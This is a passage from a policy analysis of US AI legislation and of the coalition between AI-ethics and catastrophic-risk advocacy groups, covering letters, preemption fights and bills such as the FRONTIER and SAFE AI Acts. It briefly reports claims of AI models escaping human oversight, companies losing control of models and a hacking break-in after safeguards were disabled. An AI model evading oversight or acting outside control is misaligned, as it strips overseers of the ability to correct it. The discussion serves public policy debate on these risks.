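Only the second demand is among the six measures that both camps have endorsed. The signatories mention whistleblower protection as a further measure that deserves attention. They complain that companies have not been open about incidents in which the companies lost control of a model, but they don't ask for incident reporting, and they leave out liability and the researcher safe harbor. Their first demand goes well beyond the six, because a law could require all six and still let each developer decide how safe its models must be.

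The signatories also take a side in the camps' old quarrel, writing that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and that this should now be clear. Stix and Maas had advised the camps to agree on rules and leave their reasons aside. To join this call for mandatory audits, a group concerned about biased hiring software would have had to endorse a claim about human extinction.

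Since then, the White House's new AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This partly meets the second demand, though the deadline is not a law.

### Who signed and who didn't

The 20 organizations fall roughly into these groups.

| Main concern | Signatories |
|---|---|
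| Catastrophic risk, at least in part | The Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Secure AI Project |
| Consumers, children, economic fairness or the power of technology companies | Public Knowledge, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Design It For Us, Common Sense Media, The Tech Oversight Project, Economic Security Project Action, Demand Progress Action |
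| Democracy and clean government | Common Cause, Issue One |
| Hard to place | CommonDefense.us, Humans in Control, Institute for Family Studies |

Five people signed as individuals: Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act; Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project; Girish Sastry of Guidelight; and Alexander Turner, an AI researcher. None of them is known mainly for work on AI ethics.

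Seven of the organizations had also signed the June 2025 letter backing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to the list from the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley. They are Americans for Responsible Innovation, Demand Progress (which signed the second letter as Demand Progress Action), Design It For Us, Encode, Public Knowledge, the Secure AI Project and the Tech Oversight Project. These seven come closest to a standing alliance. Three work at least partly on catastrophic risk and four on present harms.

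The rest of the coalition changed considerably between the two letters. The number of catastrophic-risk groups rose from three to seven. Most of the whistleblower specialists were missing from the letter about safety standards, which they had no obvious reason to sign. But the Center for Democracy & Technology and two groups that speak for workers, the National Employment Law Project and Working Partnerships USA, were missing too, and no union signed.

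The AI ethics camp's research institutes, DAIR, Data & Society and the AI Now Institute, are absent. So are the Algorithmic Justice League, the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). None appears to have publicly explained its absence. Some may have disliked the wording, or perhaps nobody asked them.

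Several civil-rights groups were working on a different AI issue that week. The CLARITY Act, a digital-assets bill, would let financial firms test AI systems while exempt from some lending and housing laws. On September 14, nine civil-rights, housing and consumer organizations asked Thune, Schumer and two leaders of the banking committee to reconsider the exemption. Common Cause and others (2026) cited research in which leading language models steered Black homebuyers toward areas with fewer economic opportunities. A coalition of 78 groups had already urged the Senate to drop the provision, according to JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act* (2026).

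The Senate's leaders received two letters about AI in three days, one on discrimination and one on catastrophic risk, and only Common Cause signed both.

### Fighting preemption together

The camps' alliance looks much stronger when someone tries to cancel state laws. In summer 2025, Senate Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. Its critics had little else in common, as the title of the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* suggests. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then offered a five-year version that exempted child-safety and other general laws, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

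In a June 30 letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) published, more than 130 organizations replied that the exemption would protect very little, because a law written to control AI burdens AI by design. One of their examples was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bars people from using AI to copy an artist's voice or likeness. Encode and ARI are the first signatories listed, and the Future of Life Institute signed alongside the NAACP, Access Now and Data & Society. The Senate struck the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

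That autumn, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. More than 290 state lawmakers objected, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, and this attempt also failed. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes the opposition as a mix of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon's wing of the right and Bernie Sanders's wing of the left.

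President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could displace a law like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC contested each step, arguing that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

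Colorado faced suits from xAI and the Justice Department over its 2024 act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices. EPIC said the change removed many important requirements for safety and testing. Defeating preemption in Congress evidently doesn't guarantee that state laws will survive.

The joint letters continued in 2026. In February, 30 groups signed a letter, published by ARI (2026), that compared preemption to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. They argued that Congress should not give the technology industry a second shield. By May, more than 40 organizations had asked Congress to write workers' rights into any federal AI law and to make that law a floor, "not a ceiling". The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*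 (2026) lists ARI and Encode alongside unions and civil-rights groups. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter went to Congress.

| Letter | What it was for | Signatories include, on catastrophic risk | Signatories include, on present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Removing the moratorium | ARI, Encode, Future of Life Institute | Access Now, Data & Society, NAACP |
| February 2026 | Stopping broad preemption | Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, Encode, Future of Life Institute | Common Cause, Fairplay, Public Citizen |
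| By May 2026 | Protecting workers in federal AI law | ARI, Encode, Future of Life Institute | AFL-CIO, Data & Society, Leadership Conference |
| September 14, 2026 | Keeping lending and housing laws in force for AI tests | None | Leadership Conference, Legal Defense Fund, UnidosUS |
| September 16, 2026 | Binding standards for advanced AI | Seven groups, including all of those above | Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen |

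The cooperation in these letters is mostly one-way. Catastrophic-risk groups have signed arguments about children, artists and workers that don't mention human extinction. Data & Society and the Leadership Conference were willing to sign alongside them on those terms, so they don't object to working with these groups as such. But they have not signed the letter that presents the catastrophic-risk camp's own case.

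In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht points out that a ten-year moratorium unites child-safety groups and unions against it because it "preempts everyone's favorite idea", and predicts that specific proposals will be much harder to agree on. The list of signatories in September 2026 fits that prediction fairly well.

### Would either camp trade away state laws?

So far, no organization in either camp appears to have publicly agreed to give up state laws in return for a federal rule it wants. Their reasons for refusing differ, though, and some catastrophic-risk groups have left room to negotiate.

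The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, from June 2026, could have divided the two camps, because a group that cared only about catastrophic risk would have lost little under it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan's office said the draft would cancel California's AB 2013, the law on training data that ethics advocates had wanted, and part of a law on labeling AI content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would instead be "federalized", meaning the federal government would take over their rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers, which state attorneys general could still enforce.

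Catastrophic-risk advocates still rejected the draft. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from dealing with new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He also pointed to state laws on child safety and consumer protection, which are not the alliance's main subject. This is good evidence that the joint campaign has changed what these groups will defend, although they also had another reason to reject the draft, since they thought its safety rules were too weak.

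Critics on the other side were blunter. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the bill traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Teachers' union president Randi Weingarten and flight attendants' union president Sara Nelson answered with a "hard no".

In July, Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are three of the six shared measures. Trahan's office (2026) said the bill limited preemption to the functions it gave the federal government. Other state laws would have stayed in force, including rules for businesses that use AI and protections for minors.

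Carson's response to this version reads more like a negotiating position, since a sponsor could fix all three problems it raises and still cancel some state laws. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would begin at once, while the private auditors meant to replace state oversight would take years to organize. Carson also objected that courts might apply the preemption clause to ordinary dangers to patients and consumers, and that the clause would never expire.

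Charlie Bullock, who writes on AI law for the Institute for Law & AI, made a similar argument about the June draft in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. His argument supports narrowing the preemption rather than removing it.

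In December 2025, ten whistleblower organizations wrote that federal whistleblower protection, the law they most wanted, "must never be traded for preemption". They reasoned that the right to report violations means little if Congress has abolished the laws a company might violate. Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, both prominent on catastrophic risk, also signed. The letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), is unusual in giving each camp's reasons equal standing. It cites the suicide of Adam Raine and state limits on biometric surveillance, as well as SB 53's protection for employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

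A deal might also tempt groups other than the catastrophic-risk ones. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating with Senator Blackburn over a package that would override some state AI laws while protecting children online and combating deepfakes, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Parents' groups have worked for such protections for years. If they had accepted the deal, it would have been the safety camp that lost state protections for someone else's benefit.

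The pressure to trade has eased since then. Many Democrats rejected the FRONTIER Act because of preemption, and Trahan's November revision calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law replaces only weaker state rules. Neither rival bill overrides stronger state laws either. The camps may still disagree about which rules are stronger. For example, a state might give developers 72 hours to report an incident that injures someone, while a federal law gives them a week but also covers near misses. An ethics advocate and a catastrophic-risk advocate could reasonably disagree about which of the two is stronger.

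The old bargain could also return. Democrats will control the House from January, but they need Republican votes to pass anything. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who said in October that there would be no effective national framework unless Senator Maria Cantwell got serious about preempting state rules for frontier models. Cantwell was in line to lead the Commerce Committee if Democrats won the Senate.

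### Objections from AI ethics advocates

Few people appear to have criticized the six measures as a package. Most of the objections were made in arguments about particular bills, or about the catastrophic-risk camp and its influence.

Some ethics advocates reject the way the companies describe AI, and they see the same description in the proposals of their potential allies. Timnit Gebru, for example, calls extinction claims overblown. The September letter is open to that complaint because its signatories write of models "escaping human oversight" and committing crimes. Ethics advocates would say that such language hides the people responsible. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's staff had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking.

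The letter's demands address Gebru's fear that companies will end up regulating themselves. The signatories want to take that power away because AI labs "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Her objection is therefore weak against what the coalition asked for, but stronger against the letter's wording, which an advocate would have to sign along with the demands.

A second complaint is about what the list omits. None of the six measures forbids any use of AI, limits what personal data a company may collect, gives workers a say over the software that manages them, or makes a dominant company smaller. A person who thinks the police should never use facial recognition gains little from an audit showing that the software misidentifies everyone at the same rate. Such omissions can matter a lot. Weingarten and Nelson called the June draft "a giveaway to the AI industry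 and a handful of trillion-dollar companies", even though it would have required safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, and protected whistleblowers.

J.B. Branch of Public Citizen worries about enforcement. Without federal workers to carry out the draft's rules, Branch said, "it's just words on paper". Government capacity was on Arnold and Toner's 2024 list of common ground but is not among the six measures.

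Supporters can answer that a short list doesn't prevent anyone from campaigning for more, and the workers' letter is evidence that some catastrophic-risk groups will help. But signing a letter takes far less work than getting a bill through Congress, which takes years of staff time. The September signatories named whistleblower protection and child safety on chatbots as other measures that deserve attention, but they didn't mention discrimination, privacy or labor rights anywhere in their letter. The complaint about omissions is the ethics camp's best objection, and the safety groups could answer it by spending money and staff time on those subjects.

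The third worry is that ethics advocates who join the coalition strengthen a rival. At a Stanford workshop that brought the two fields together, Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA argued that the AI safety community's shared beliefs had made it enviably good at building a field and spreading its ideas. The workshop report, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, adds that such uniformity risks shutting other people out. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who is not an ally of the ethics camp, has similarly called much of the safety community "a giant homogenous blob of correlated views". If that is right, a civil-rights group that signs a joint letter may lend its reputation to a movement that will keep setting the agenda without it.

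Writing from the safety side, Deogin (2023) argues in *We are fighting a shared battle* that both camps face the same opponent, a few AI companies that impose risks on everyone without oversight. In Deogin's view, it doesn't matter politically whether the companies' models are "stochastic parrots" or close to superintelligence, because the same people are making the decisions. Deogin calls on the safety community to join the ethics camp's fight and concedes that ethics advocates identified the core of the problem first.

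On those terms, the ethics camp would lead the coalition rather than serve it. The argument works well for rules on frontier developers, but much less well for rules on tenant-screening software or police face-matching systems, which may come from companies with no interest in building superintelligence. Deogin's essay also shows only that someone on the safety side made a generous offer. The camps have worked together a good deal since, but the September letter is not the kind of alliance Deogin described, given its theory of risk and who did not sign it.

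### Objections from catastrophic-risk advocates

Critics on the safety side complain that the shared measures inform the public but stop nothing. A developer could publish a candid safety framework, pass its audit, report every incident and treat its whistleblowers well, then train a model it can't control without breaking any of those rules. Liability would apply only afterward, and only if anyone survived to sue.

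The September signatories largely accept this. They write that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. Carson raised the same problem with the FRONTIER Act, which let developers weigh for themselves the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model. Carson credited the bill with letting the government halt a release, but said that leaving the first decision to AI labs "should not be taken lightly".

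Advocates who want more can choose from several proposals. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which amounts to licensing. The SAFE AI Act would let federal officials limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider the oversight requirement the act's most important feature because it could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders comes from the labor left, so a ban may attract people whom the September letter did not.

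One reply is that stronger powers, such as licensing, depend on weaker ones, such as audits. An official who licenses models has to learn what those models can do from auditors, incident reports or whistleblowers. Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organizations. Even a pause would need inspectors and whistleblowers, since a company could keep training in secret. This is a convincing reason to support audits and whistleblower protection regardless of what other measures one favors, but it doesn't show that Congress should pass them first and leave the power to block a model for later.

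People who want a halt have evidently decided they can support lesser measures in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute signed the September letter, and so did Bourgon, whose institute's leaders have called for an international stop to the race toward superintelligence. Supporting the letter was easier because the signatories described their demands as a minimum.

There may not be time to proceed in stages. By November 2026, some people expected AI to be training more powerful successors without human help as soon as the following summer, and part of the safety community had given up on legislation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, called that conclusion "not just defeatist, but premature". Their summary of the SAFE AI Act shows why others are less hopeful. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model,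 but most of the bill's other measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the most alarming forecasts are right, the audits would begin about a year too late.
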